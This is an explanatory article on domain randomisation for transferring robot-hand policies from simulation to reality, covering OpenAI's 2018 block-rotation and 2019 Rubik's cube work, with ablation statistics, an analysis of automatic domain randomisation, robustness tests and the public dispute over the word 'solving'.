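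| What varied | Range or size | When redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Block dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default | Each episode |
| Masses of the block and the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default | Each episode |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default | Each episode |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times the default | Each episode |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times the default | Each episode |
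| Gravity | Bell-shaped, with a spread of 0.4 m/s² in each direction | Each episode |
| Error in fingertip positions | 1 mm constant, plus 2 mm fresh | Constant part each episode, fresh part each step |
| Error in block position | 5 mm constant, plus 1 mm fresh | The same |
| Error in block orientation | 0.1 radians constant, plus 0.1 radians fresh | The same |
| Additive error in motor commands | 1.5% of their range constant, plus 5% fresh | The same |
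| Delay | Each motor has an even chance of lagging by 80 ms | Each episode |

The errors are standard deviations. Most of the physical ranges are narrower than those Peng and colleagues used for their robot arm, which pushed objects. A typical change in gravity is equivalent to tilting the hand by about two degrees.

Andrychowicz and colleagues called the imperfections they had to add to the simulator "unmodeled effects", including the delays and command errors in the table. One was backlash, the slack in the tendons. When a motor reverses, it has to take up this slack before the joint moves. The added model tracks the slack at each joint and holds back a command until the motor has taken it up. The amount of slack varied between episodes around values estimated from the real hand.

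The simulator also imitated the motion-capture system's tendency to sometimes lose track of a marker. It froze each fingertip reading for a second at a time, with a probability of 0.2 per second. It also froze a reading whenever another finger or the block came close enough to hide the marker.

The simulator also pushed the block at random. At the start of each episode it drew a probability between 0.1% and 10%, and at each step it applied a new push with that probability. Pushes came about once every 80 seconds at the lowest probability and more than once a second at the highest. A typical push in any one direction had a force of about a tenth of the block's weight, and half of that force remained after five and a half seconds. The pushes make it risky for a policy to rely on the simulator's exact prediction of how the block will move, and do not imitate any particular force on the real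 hand.

The vision network trained separately, on rendered images with random lighting, contrast, camera positions and robot colours. The block's colours stayed close to measured values, with hue varying by only 1%, much less than in Tobin and colleagues' images.

### The cost of training

Without randomisation, the policy learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated experience. With all the randomisations, it needed about 100 years to reach the same performance, because it had to cope with many different versions of the physics. On 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, training took about 1.5 hours without randomisation and about 50 hours with it.

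Faster simulators have since reduced the computing power this training needs. *Isaac Gym* (2021) repeated the randomised task in a new simulator running on a single graphics processor. A policy without memory passed 20 consecutive successes in under an hour, compared with 30 hours on OpenAI's system. The repeat experiment left out the delays and backlash and did not use a real hand, so it confirms that a policy can learn the randomised task but provides no evidence about transfer.

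### Performance on the real hand

Even with all randomisations, the policy performed worse on the real hand than in simulation. It had a median of 50 consecutive successes in simulation and 13 on the real hand, with means of 43.4 and 18.8. With the camera-based vision network, the median fell from 33 in simulation to 11.5 on the real hand.

Most simulated trials reached the limit of 50 targets, so the averages understate the drop. In ten published trials on the real hand, the policy reached 188 targets and failed at nine, a failure rate of about 4.6% per target. One trial ended at the limit without a failure. If every target is equally hard, the simulated mean of 43.4 corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.6%. By this estimate, failures were about eight times as common on the real hand. The policy trained without randomisation reached 11 targets in its ten real trials and failed at ten,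 nearly half of those it attempted.

Changing the task also made a large difference. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, so Andrychowicz and colleagues trained another policy with that joint locked. Its median on the real hand was 28.5, more than double the free-wrist policy's median, although the two sets of trials took place at different times.

### How firm are the differences?

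Andrychowicz and colleagues report no significance tests for the ablation, but they list the score of every real trial. The failure rates above and the last two columns of the table below are new calculations from those scores.

Pairing each of one policy's ten trials with each of another's gives 100 comparisons. If the policies were equally good, each would win about 50, counting a tie as half a win. The Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank-based test, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability is below 5%, which here requires the better policy to win about 77 of the 100 comparisons.

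| Removed from training | Block tracking | Median | Mean | Pairs won by full randomisation | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Motion capture | 13 | 18.8 | – | – |
| Everything | Motion capture | 0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.1% |
| Physics randomisation | Motion capture | 2 | 3.5 | 81.5 | 2% |
| Unmodelled effects | Motion capture | 2 | 3.5 | 85 | 1% |
| Observation noise | Motion capture | 8.5 | 15.1 | 53.5 | 80% |
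| Nothing | Cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 | 73.5 | 8% |

The policy trained with full randomisation was clearly better than the one trained with none, which failed to reach the first target in six of its ten trials. It was also better than the policy without physics randomisation and the one without the unmodelled effects. All three differences remain significant after applying Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for testing several differences at once, to the four motion-capture comparisons.

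Removing either physics randomisation or the unmodelled effects hurt performance almost as much as removing all randomisation, so neither was enough without the other. But the policy trained without physics randomisation beat the policy trained with no randomisation in about 86 of 100 pairs, so the remaining noise and added imperfections evidently helped somewhat.

The results for observation noise are much weaker. With motion capture, the medians suggest a benefit (13 with the noise and 8.5 without), but the policy trained with the noise did better in only about 54 of 100 pairs of trials. Ten trials per policy are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Andrychowicz and colleagues think the noise mattered little here because motion capture is so precise, with a position error of about 0.02 mm.

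The researchers expected the noise to matter more with cameras, and the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5 when they removed it. This fits Peng and colleagues' result that sensor noise was important for the pushing arm. However, a split of about 74 to 26 falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the noise can only help, would just pass, with a p-value of 4%. The noise plausibly helped with cameras, but more trials were needed to confirm it.

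It also provides little evidence about errors larger than those in training. On real images, the vision network's average error was 9.3 mm in position and 5.0 degrees in rotation. Andrychowicz and colleagues say its errors exceeded the noise the policy had trained with, but this is true only of position, where the larger part of the training noise had a standard deviation of 5 mm. The rotation error was smaller than the training noise of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. Using cameras therefore exposed the policy to errors at most slightly beyond its training range.

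### Strengths and weaknesses of the comparison

The hand often broke, and repairs changed how it behaved. If the team had tested one policy before a repair and another after it, a change in the hand could have looked like an effect of randomisation. They avoided this by interleaving the trials of the five motion-capture policies on the same robot. They tested the two camera conditions at a different time, so only comparisons within each group are fair. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies that learn from demonstrations, follows the same principle and also describes keeping the operator unaware of which policy is running, a precaution that Andrychowicz and colleagues do not mention.

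Ten trials per condition is few, but normal. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, found that ten was the most common number among studies that reported trials per condition. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which proposes a better statistical test for comparing robot policies, notes that robot manipulation evaluations are often limited to 10–60 trials. The count of consecutive successes at least gives more information than a single pass or fail for each trial.

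The team trained only one policy for each condition, which is a more serious problem. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, so two runs with different seeds but otherwise identical settings produce different networks. Andrychowicz and colleagues reply that they had seen almost no instability in training. However, stable scores in simulation do not guarantee that every network will transfer equally well. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022), the seed that produced the best policy in simulation produced a relatively poor one on the real robot. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) tested five separately trained policies per method on two robot tasks and found that results with ordinary randomisation varied unpredictably from one policy to the next.

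More trials of the same networks would not solve this problem. The rank tests show that one network was better than another on this hand, but not whether one way of training is better than another. Only five motion-capture policies can be compared to answer that. The two trained with both physics randomisation and the unmodelled effects had the two highest medians, which would happen by luck one time in ten if the type of training made no difference. The gap between those two and the other three is so large that luck seems an unlikely explanation, but the experiment has no repeated training runs to measure how much luck matters.

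The ablation also removed randomisations only in groups. "Physics" covers mass, friction, damping, gravity and several other properties, and "unmodelled effects" ranges from backlash to lost markers. The results therefore don't show whether any single randomisation, such as the random pushes or the delays, was essential or irrelevant. Peng and colleagues had removed randomisations separately, but for a different robot and task.

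### The role of calibration

The ranges in the table multiply default values, many of which came from measurements of the real hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a few minutes of finger movements, then adjusted the simulator until its joints followed the same paths. They adjusted 264 values, including the damping and stiffness of joints and the strength and backlash of motors. The fingers moved without a block, so this did not measure friction between the fingers and a block.

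Calibration was not enough by itself. The policy trained without randomisation in the basic simulator, presumably with these calibrated values, had a median of 0 on the real hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues do not report the opposite test, with wide ranges around uncalibrated values. They say only that they found it important to centre the ranges on reasonable physical values. The experiment therefore shows what randomisation adds to a calibrated simulator, but not whether it can replace calibration.

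Engineers also adjusted the randomisation ranges by hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI attributes the 2018 results to "multiple months of iterative manual tuning" and says the team tuned the simulator and its randomisations to match changes in the hardware. The policy was never trained on data from the real hand, so the transfer was zero-shot in the usual sense. But the real hand influenced the engineers' choice of training conditions, so a robot they had never handled would be a harder test.

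### Other objects and other differences

The team tried two more shapes. For an octagonal prism, they took a policy trained on the block and trained it further on the prism in simulation, using the randomisations designed for the block. The resulting policy had a median of 30 in simulation and 5 on the real hand. OpenAI presented this as evidence that randomisations developed for one object can be reused to train policies for others with similar properties. The test does not show that the policy could handle an unfamiliar shape, because it had already practised with a simulated prism.

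With a sphere, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They had not randomised any of the simulator's settings for rolling, and a rolling object may be more sensitive to small flaws in the hand, such as screw holes. In either case, the policy faced a difference between simulation and reality that its training had not covered. Such a difference sometimes caused failures even with the block, when an edge caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand lacked.

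During development, one engineer consistently got better results than his colleagues from the same policy. OpenAI eventually traced the difference to his faster laptop, which hid a timing bug that was harming performance for everyone else. An apparently trivial change outside the hand could therefore affect a score. OpenAI does not say whether that policy had trained with random delays, so the episode may not be a failure of randomisation.

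The policy trained with full randomisation tolerated some differences that training had never included, since the real hand had soft fingertips and stretching tendons and the simulated one did not. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not measure the real block's friction against the fingers or test blocks of different weights, so we don't know how far this tolerance extended or where the real system lay relative to the training ranges. They established that randomisation greatly improved transfer to one carefully calibrated hand in its condition at the time. When OpenAI ran the same policy again in 2019, after changes to the hand and the simulator, its mean score had dropped from 18.8 to 4.0.

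## Did widening the randomisation automatically improve the robot hand in 2019?

The drop from 18.8 to 4.0 is a test of robustness because the policy was the same both times. OpenAI attributes the drop to changes in both the physical set-up and the simulator. But changing a simulator cannot affect how an already trained policy performs on a robot, so the cause must lie in the hand or the equipment around it. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips to improve their grip, fitted a larger pulley at the wrist and better tendon tensioners, moved the tracking lights' cables inside the fingers, and manually reset the motors' maximum torque.

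Most of these improvements were meant to stop the hand breaking. Yet a policy trained with randomised friction and motor strength lost nearly four-fifths of its score. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop. If we pair the trials as before, the 2018 trials win 84.5 of 100 pairs, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

A new policy trained on the old ranges in the updated simulator didn't help either, averaging only 2.7 on the hand. OpenAI designed *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR) to replace the manual tuning that the 2018 ranges had needed.

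### How the ranges widen

ADR starts in a single environment and adds variety only as fast as the policy learns to handle it. For the hand, it works as follows:

1. Set every property to its calibrated value, so that each range starts with no width.
2. Pick one property at random, and toss a coin to choose the lower or upper end of its range. Fix the property at that end, draw all the others from their own ranges, and run an episode.
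3. Add the number of consecutive successes to a list of results for that end of that range.
4. When the list has 240 results, average them. If the average is 20 or more, move that end outwards by one step. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards by one step. Otherwise leave it alone. Then empty the list and continue.

The policy learns from two kinds of episode. About half follow this procedure, and in the rest the simulator draws every property at random from its current range.

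For example, ADR controls the size of the Rubik's cube through a number $\lambda$, which starts at 0 and changes in steps of 0.02. The simulated cube is $57\,e^{0.15\lambda}$ millimetres wide. If the first 240 results at the upper end of the range average 24 successes, the upper end moves to $\lambda=0.02$, and the simulator can now draw cubes up to 57.17 mm wide. Meanwhile, other ranges widen too, which makes the task harder. If the next 240 results there average only 9 successes, the upper end moves back to 57 mm. If they average 21, it moves up to 57.34 mm.

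By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 mm. The range had widened by about 50 steps in each direction, so this one property needed at least 24,000 test episodes. The ranges for the block also became much wider than the ones set by hand in 2018. Its size varied by about 16% either way, compared with 5% before, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², whereas a typical deviation in 2018 was 0.4 m/s².

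The policy may not be reliable throughout a wide range. ADR widens a range when the policy averages 20 successes per episode, out of a possible 50. It also tests the ends of the ranges one property at a time, so it never specifically checks whether the policy can handle a cube that is large, heavy and slippery all at once.

ADR also can't widen the range of a property that the simulator lacks. To imitate unknown effects, the team added neural networks with random weights, drawing new ones for each episode. Such a network receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube and produces motor commands, which the simulator blends with the policy's own. It also applies forces and twists to the cube. Because its weights stay fixed during an episode, the disturbances depend on the situation in a consistent way, as an unknown quirk of a real hand might. ADR controls the strength of the disturbances.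 Random networks worked better than networks trained to make the policy fail, at least when the team tested the policies in other simulated environments.

### Measuring how wide the ranges are

OpenAI measures the overall breadth of randomisation by the *ADR entropy*, the average logarithm of the range widths:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of properties, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for property $i$, on the same scale as $\lambda$. The unit is nats per dimension, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A range one unit wide contributes zero. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which uses ADR to train a robot hand to turn a cube, explains that negative values therefore correspond to widths below one.

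Differences in entropy are easier to interpret than the values themselves. If the entropy per dimension rises by $h$ nats, the geometric mean of the ranges' widths grows by a factor of $e^h$. A rise of 0.27 nats therefore makes the ranges about 31% wider on average, since $e^{0.27}\approx1.31$.

The measure gives every property equal weight, so doubling the range of something that hardly affects the task raises the entropy as much as doubling the range of friction. The values also depend on the scale chosen for each $\lambda$, so comparisons between tasks with different lists of properties mean little.

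### The block on the real hand

OpenAI first tested ADR on the block task from 2018, running ten trials of each policy on the real hand and 500 in simulation. The simulated trials used the manual randomisation ranges from 2018.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
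| 2018 policy, run again | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Manual ranges, newly trained | 13.8 days | At most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | Long run | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | Long run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the newly trained policy with manual ranges and the large ADR policy, because they had the same network design, training settings, computing power and training time. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, probably because it had trained on the ranges used in that test. On the real hand, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 successes and the manual policy 2.7. The ADR policy won 88 of 100 pairs of trials, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. It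 also took about 4.5 seconds per target, compared with 32 for the manual policy.

This is good evidence that one network transferred better than the other, but, as in 2018, OpenAI tested only one network for each training method. The two also differed in more than the width of their ranges. ADR introduced variations gradually, and its policy trained with the random networks, which the 2018 randomisations did not include. The result therefore supports ADR as a whole over the old manual ranges, but does not show which part of it helped.

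The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single training run, so later snapshots had both wider ranges and more training. Between the medium and large snapshots, the ranges became about 30% wider and the score on the hand quadrupled, but training time also tripled. The medium snapshot's ranges were on average at least 24% wider than the manual policy's, and the two scored about the same. But the medium snapshot had trained for only a third as long, which may have cancelled out a benefit from the wider ranges.

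The XXL policy did best, with four of its ten trials reaching the limit of 50. Its mean was 1.7 times the 2018 result and its median more than three times, while OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describes ADR's performance as eventually double the baseline. But when each XXL trial is compared with each of the original 2018 trials, counting ties as half, the XXL policy wins only 71.5 of 100 pairs. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 11% of the time, and the hand had also changed between the two sets of trials. The evidence that the XXL policy beat the large ADR policy is somewhat firmer, because both used the same version of the hand and the XXL policy won 79 of 100 pairs, which chance would produce about 3% of the time.

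### Does it matter that the ranges widen gradually?

Policies learned faster when ADR widened the ranges gradually than when they trained on wide ranges from the start. OpenAI took the final ranges from its small, medium, large and XL policies, trained a new policy on each fixed set, and compared them with a normal ADR run of the same length. The ADR run reached a high score much sooner than any of them, and the wider the fixed ranges, the more slowly the policy learned.

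These tests took place only in simulation, on the 2018 ranges. They show that starting with easy conditions speeds up learning, but not that it makes a fully trained policy transfer better. Given enough time, the policies trained on fixed ranges might have caught up. OpenAI suspects that such policies never would if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, because an untrained policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

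Wide randomisation did prevent learning in a later experiment on another robot. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-jointed arm to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. The policies had no advance information about the location of the box's centre of mass, which the simulator randomised along with 16 other properties. The team trained ten policies on fixed, wide ranges, and none learned any useful behaviour. This approach failed in all 30 trials on the real arm, while policies trained without randomisation succeeded 13% of the time and those trained with ADR 27%.

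ADR succeeded eight times and no randomisation four times, a gap that would arise by chance about a third of the time. Tiboni and colleagues' method, which also widens the ranges gradually, had a 60% success rate. It looks for the most varied conditions in which the policy should still succeed at least half the time, and uses every training episode to adjust all the ranges together. In ADR, each result can move only one end of one range. Tiboni and colleagues think ADR therefore widened its ranges too slowly to prepare the policy for the real arm.

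Since they were promoting a rival method, they may not have tuned ADR as carefully as their own. But in their simulations, which covered six tasks with ten training runs per method, ADR's progress varied considerably from one run to the next. This makes it harder to trust a comparison between single runs, such as OpenAI's comparison of ADR with manual ranges on the block.

### Randomised images

OpenAI also applied ADR to the vision network, which now had to estimate how far each face of the cube had turned as well as the cube's position and orientation. To see what randomisation contributed, OpenAI trained this network with and without it, three times each, and reported the best result for each version:

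| Training images | Orientation error, simulated | Orientation error, real | Position error, real | Top-face angle error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomisation | 6.5° | 7.8° | 6.5 mm | 15.9° |
| No randomisation | 4.0° | 128.8° | 69.4 mm | 85.3° |

Without randomisation, the network estimated orientation more accurately on simulated images, but on real images it did no better than random guessing, which would give an average error of about 127 degrees. Its position estimates were off by more than the width of the cube.

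Automatic widening of the ranges added far less. For vision, automatic domain randomisation (ADR) starts with no randomisation and widens a range when at least 70% of the network's estimates meet accuracy targets such as 5 degrees and 5 mm. After about the same training time as the network with manual randomisation, the ADR network had errors of 7.5 degrees, 6.2 mm and 13.8 degrees on real images. Its orientation error on its own simulated images rose to 15.8 degrees because those images had become so varied that they were harder to interpret than the real ones.

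Some randomisation was essential for this network, and broader randomisation improved it modestly. The comparison is cleaner than any of the block comparisons because only the training images changed. But like Tobin and colleagues' detector, the network learned from labelled examples and took no actions.

### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is harder to manipulate than a block because its parts move and can jam. The team simplified the task by having the hand turn only the top face. To turn another face, the hand first flipped the cube to bring that face to the top. Each quarter turn or flip counted as one success.

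Every trial started with a solved cube, and the hand had to scramble it by following a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. Scrambling the cube is as difficult for the hand as solving it, and starting with a solved cube meant the team didn't have to scramble it correctly before each trial. Each completed turn or flip counted as a success, so a full scramble took 43 successes and half a scramble took 22, including 15 quarter turns. A trial ended at 50 successes, when the hand dropped the cube, or after 128 seconds without a success.

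In most of the tests, the cameras supplied only the cube's position and orientation, while electronic sensors inside it measured how far each face had turned. In the last test, the cameras had to supply both measurements, so the team cut a corner off the sticker at the centre of each face to make the face's angle visible in a single image.

| Policy | Face angles from | ADR entropy | Mean | Median | Half a scramble | Full scramble |
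|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors | At most −0.569 | 1.8 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about 2 weeks | Sensors | −0.084 | 3.8 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Sensors | 0.467 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors | 0.479 | 26.8 | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 0.479 | 12.8 | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

The percentages are rough because each row has only ten trials. Six successful trials out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Two of the six trials that reached half a scramble had exactly 22 successes, the minimum needed, and another trial ended at 42, one short of a full scramble.

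Removing the sensors cut the best policy's mean number of successes by more than half. Five of the ten trials with cameras alone ended after three or four successes. The sensors had an average error of about 6 degrees, while the vision network was off by about 14 to 16 degrees for the top face. These errors matter because the team counted the faces as aligned only when each was within about 6 degrees of straight, and a misaligned face can stop the others from turning.

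### The dispute over "solving"

OpenAI announced the results on 15 October 2019, and an argument about the title soon followed. The policy controlled the fingers, but a standard program, the Kociemba solver, chose the sequence of turns. Some readers missed this. The Next Web cites a Washington Post headline saying that the hand had "Learned to Solve a Rubik's Cube on its Own".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called the work impressive but the presentation misleading. He suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that he also objected to the sensors, the low success rate on hard scrambles and the lack of tests with other objects. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but disliked the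 "weapons-grade press releases". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism".

OpenAI's use of a solver to choose the Rubik's cube moves doesn't weaken the evidence about transfer, because existing software already finds those moves easily. Both the paper and the announcement named the solver, and the paper stated that the problem was sensing and control. Liang and Kurenkov interpreted the project the same way in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*.

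A more serious issue is that the announcement gave the success rates of 60% and 20% without saying that they depended on a cube with built-in sensors, although it included that cube in its list of prototypes. Marcus wrote that without sensors the success rate for fully unscrambling the cube was zero, and Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied "Not true Gary." The published trials support Marcus. In ten attempts with cameras alone, the hand completed half a scramble twice but never a full one. Zaremba acknowledged that the results without sensors were weaker and blamed the vision system.

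### Did wider ranges cause the improvement?

OpenAI points out that policies with higher ADR entropy transferred better, which is true in both tables. But ADR widens a range only when the policy is doing well at the edge of that range. Anything that makes the policy more skilful, such as longer training or a better network, will therefore also widen its ranges. Entropy and performance would rise together even if the wider ranges did not help.

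The manual policies have no such link, because engineers fixed their ranges in advance. This makes the comparisons at equal training time the most useful. On the block, ADR's ranges were at least 60% wider than the manual ones, and performance clearly improved. The ranges were wider by about the same factor on the Rubik's cube, but the improvement was not clear. Neither policy got beyond eight successes in any trial, and the ADR policy won only 65 of 100 pairs, a result that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. The cube may have been too hard for either policy to learn in two weeks at a quarter of OpenAI's usual computing power.

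The entropies of the two manual policies are also indirect estimates. To get them, OpenAI froze each finished policy and let ADR adjust the ranges around it until they stopped changing. The result measures how much variation the policy could tolerate, and OpenAI treats it as an upper limit on the entropy of the ranges used in training.

The difference between the two long Rubik's cube runs is even harder to explain by width. The XXL policy's ranges were only about 1% wider on average than the XL policy's, yet its mean score was 50% higher. With a split of 69.5 pairs to 30.5, this difference could be luck (the probability is about 15%). If it is real, average width probably didn't cause it, though a few important ranges may have widened while others shrank.

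The rise from 3.8 successes after two weeks to 17.8 and 26.8 after the long runs reflects many other factors as well as wider ranges. The long runs lasted for months and used 64 graphics processors and more than 29,000 processor cores. In total, the Rubik's cube training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During this work, the team also improved the simulator, revised ADR itself, adjusted the training settings and changed the network's design. When a new design could not reuse the old network's weights, they trained the new network to imitate the old one and continued from there.

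The team measured the effect of one of these changes separately. In the original simulator, the two outer joints of each finger bent together, whereas on the real hand one bends before the other. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys and recalibrated the joints. They then trained one policy in each version of the simulator on a simpler cube with only two movable faces. On the real hand, the average number of face turns rose from 4.8 with the old simulator to 14.3 with the new one. This again compares only one network per simulator, over ten trials each, but a threefold gain from a better simulator is hard to reconcile with the announcement's statement that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world".

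To test width directly, researchers could cap the ranges at several different limits, train a policy under each cap for the same time in the same simulator, and run all the policies on the hand. ADR already has a setting for the maximum value of each end of a range, so the test would need only several more long training runs. OpenAI did not report such a test. Other laboratories have not filled such gaps in robot learning more generally. When He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers, they found no independent replication that met their definition.

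## Could the robot hand cope with conditions it had not trained on?

Nobody interfered with the hand in the scored trials of 2019. In separate tests, OpenAI's team fitted it with a rubber glove, strapped several fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI's paper, reports that the policy still managed multiple flips and face turns under all of these conditions, though the team did not quantify the tests. In its announcement, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the hand could perform "most flips and face rotations", though not at peak performance. It published no count of attempts, moves or drops to support either statement, so the tests show that the hand could still make some moves under each disturbance, but not how often it failed.

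### How unfamiliar were the disturbances?

None of the objects appeared in training, but some of their effects resembled things that did:

| Disturbance | Closest thing in training | What was new | Degree of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber glove | Varied friction and varied sizes of the hand's parts | A stretchy layer over the whole hand | Friction inside or beyond the range; the layer of a new kind |
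| Tied fingers | Varied joint limits; motor commands partly overridden | A strap that makes fingers move together | New kind |
| Blanket | Varied lighting, colours and camera positions | A large object hiding the hand and cube | New kind |
| Pen and giraffe | Forces and twists on the cube | Contact with another object, which the cameras can also see | Force inside or beyond the range; the contact of a new kind |

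The random neural networks in the simulator produced the forces and overrode the commands. OpenAI drew the strength of these disturbances separately for each joint and each piece of the cube, so in some simulations certain joints responded poorly to commands or certain pieces received hard pushes. Training in these simulations partly prepared the policy for a poke, and perhaps for a finger that could not move freely.

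OpenAI published neither the glove's friction nor the final range of friction used in training, so we can't tell whether the glove fell outside that range. The blanket is the clearest example of a kind of change that wasn't in training, but it mainly tested the vision network, which estimated the cube's position and orientation. The angles of the faces probably came from sensors inside the cube, which a blanket can't block.

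### Wiping the memory, changing the physics and breaking a joint

OpenAI ran the quantitative tests in simulation. In each trial, the policy only flipped the cube, up to 50 times, and OpenAI averaged the results over 10,000 trials. It applied a disturbance after the 10th flip and another after the 30th. Separate trials with only face turns gave similar results.

In undisturbed trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. Failures were also most common in the first few flips. OpenAI expected this pattern from a policy that learns about its environment as it goes along.

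When the team wiped the policy's memory but left the cube and the physics unchanged, flips slowed and then sped up again, but the flips just after the wipe were still much faster than the first flip of a trial. OpenAI explains that every trial starts with the cube in a random position, whereas after ten flips it is already well placed in the hand. Part of the 1.6-second improvement in undisturbed trials therefore comes from a better grip rather than learning. Failures stayed close to zero after the wipe, probably for the same reason.

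In another test, the team drew new values for all the randomised properties in the middle of a trial, while the policy kept its memory of the old ones. The new values came from the training ranges, but the change was unusually abrupt. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but failures were more common than after the memory wipe. OpenAI suggests the policy was still acting in ways that suited the old physics.

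Out-of-date memories may cause these failures, but a sudden loss of friction could make any policy drop a cube. Wiping the policy's memory when the physics changes would help to distinguish the two explanations. If out-of-date memories are the cause, a policy with a blank memory should fail less often.

Disabling a random joint was the test closest to a new kind of shift. The probability of failure jumped and then gradually fell. A policy that started the trial with a broken joint kept improving over all 50 flips but never fully matched a policy with an intact hand. When the joint broke during the trial, the policy never quite matched even the one that had started with a broken joint.

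OpenAI offers two explanations for that last gap. The policy may have fixed some information in its memory too firmly to revise it, or it may have had ten fewer flips in which to learn about the broken joint. A simpler explanation is that the hand may have had more broken joints. OpenAI describes a joint breaking after flip 10 and after flip 30. If the second break came on top of the first, the hand had two broken joints for the last 20 flips while the comparison hand had one. Whether one joint was broken or two, the hand may have been unable to work as fast as an intact one. To find out how much of the loss was avoidable, OpenAI would have needed a policy trained specifically with that joint disabled.

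### Can failures fall without any learning?

OpenAI calculated the average times only from trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials with difficult physics would end early and drop out of the average, which would then improve even if the policy learned nothing. The precaution is sensible, but it excludes every trial in which the policy failed partway.

The failure rates lack this protection. Suppose half of all joint breaks are serious and make the policy fail on 20% of flips, while the other half are minor and make it fail on 1%. On the first flip after the break, 10.5% of trials fail. Ten flips later, most trials with serious breaks have ended in failure, and the failure rate among the remaining trials is only about 3%, even though the policy has not adapted. The falling failure rate after a joint breaks is therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than the falling times.

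OpenAI says in its announcement that the network is much more likely to fail during the first few moves because it is still adapting to the physical world. The published trials on the real hand give this claim mixed support. With the sensor-equipped cube, the two policies that trained longest completed their first five moves in all 20 trials, and their 18 failures all came later, at a rate of about 5% per move. With cameras alone, five of ten trials failed on the fourth or fifth move. Every trial used the same sequence of moves, so these patterns may reflect which moves were difficult rather than how much the policy had adapted.

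### Does the memory do the work?

In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues compared their policy with two versions without memory. All three trained with the full set of randomisations. On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 consecutive successes, and the memoryless versions had medians of 3.5 and 3. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time.

The difference is large but uncertain. If we pair the trials as before, the policy with memory wins 77.5 of 100 pairs against one memoryless version and 78.5 against the other. Chance would produce splits this uneven about 4% and 3% of the time, respectively, and neither result is statistically significant after Holm's correction for two comparisons. The team also tested the three policies at different times, so changes in the hand may have contributed to the difference. In the 2019 rerun, the policy with memory scored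 below both memoryless versions.

The simulated results are more informative about the cause. The policy with memory did better than both memoryless versions with randomisation, but without it, memory made no difference to final performance or learning speed. Memory therefore seems to help specifically with variation, as the theory of adaptation predicts. However, randomised training also included noisy readings and delays, and a policy with memory can average out noise without identifying anything about its environment.

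OpenAI therefore looked for information about the environment in the memory itself. In 2019, the team trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the policy's internal state whether a property of the environment was above or below average, then tested it in new simulated environments. At the start of a trial, the probe did little better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but within seconds it could classify cubes as large or small with more than 80% accuracy. For the mass of the Rubik's cube, its accuracy was only 50 to 60%.

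The researchers suggest that the policy stores information useful for its task. A larger cube makes a face harder to turn, while extra weight matters less. The policy for the plain block, which tosses the block to flip it, stored more information about mass.

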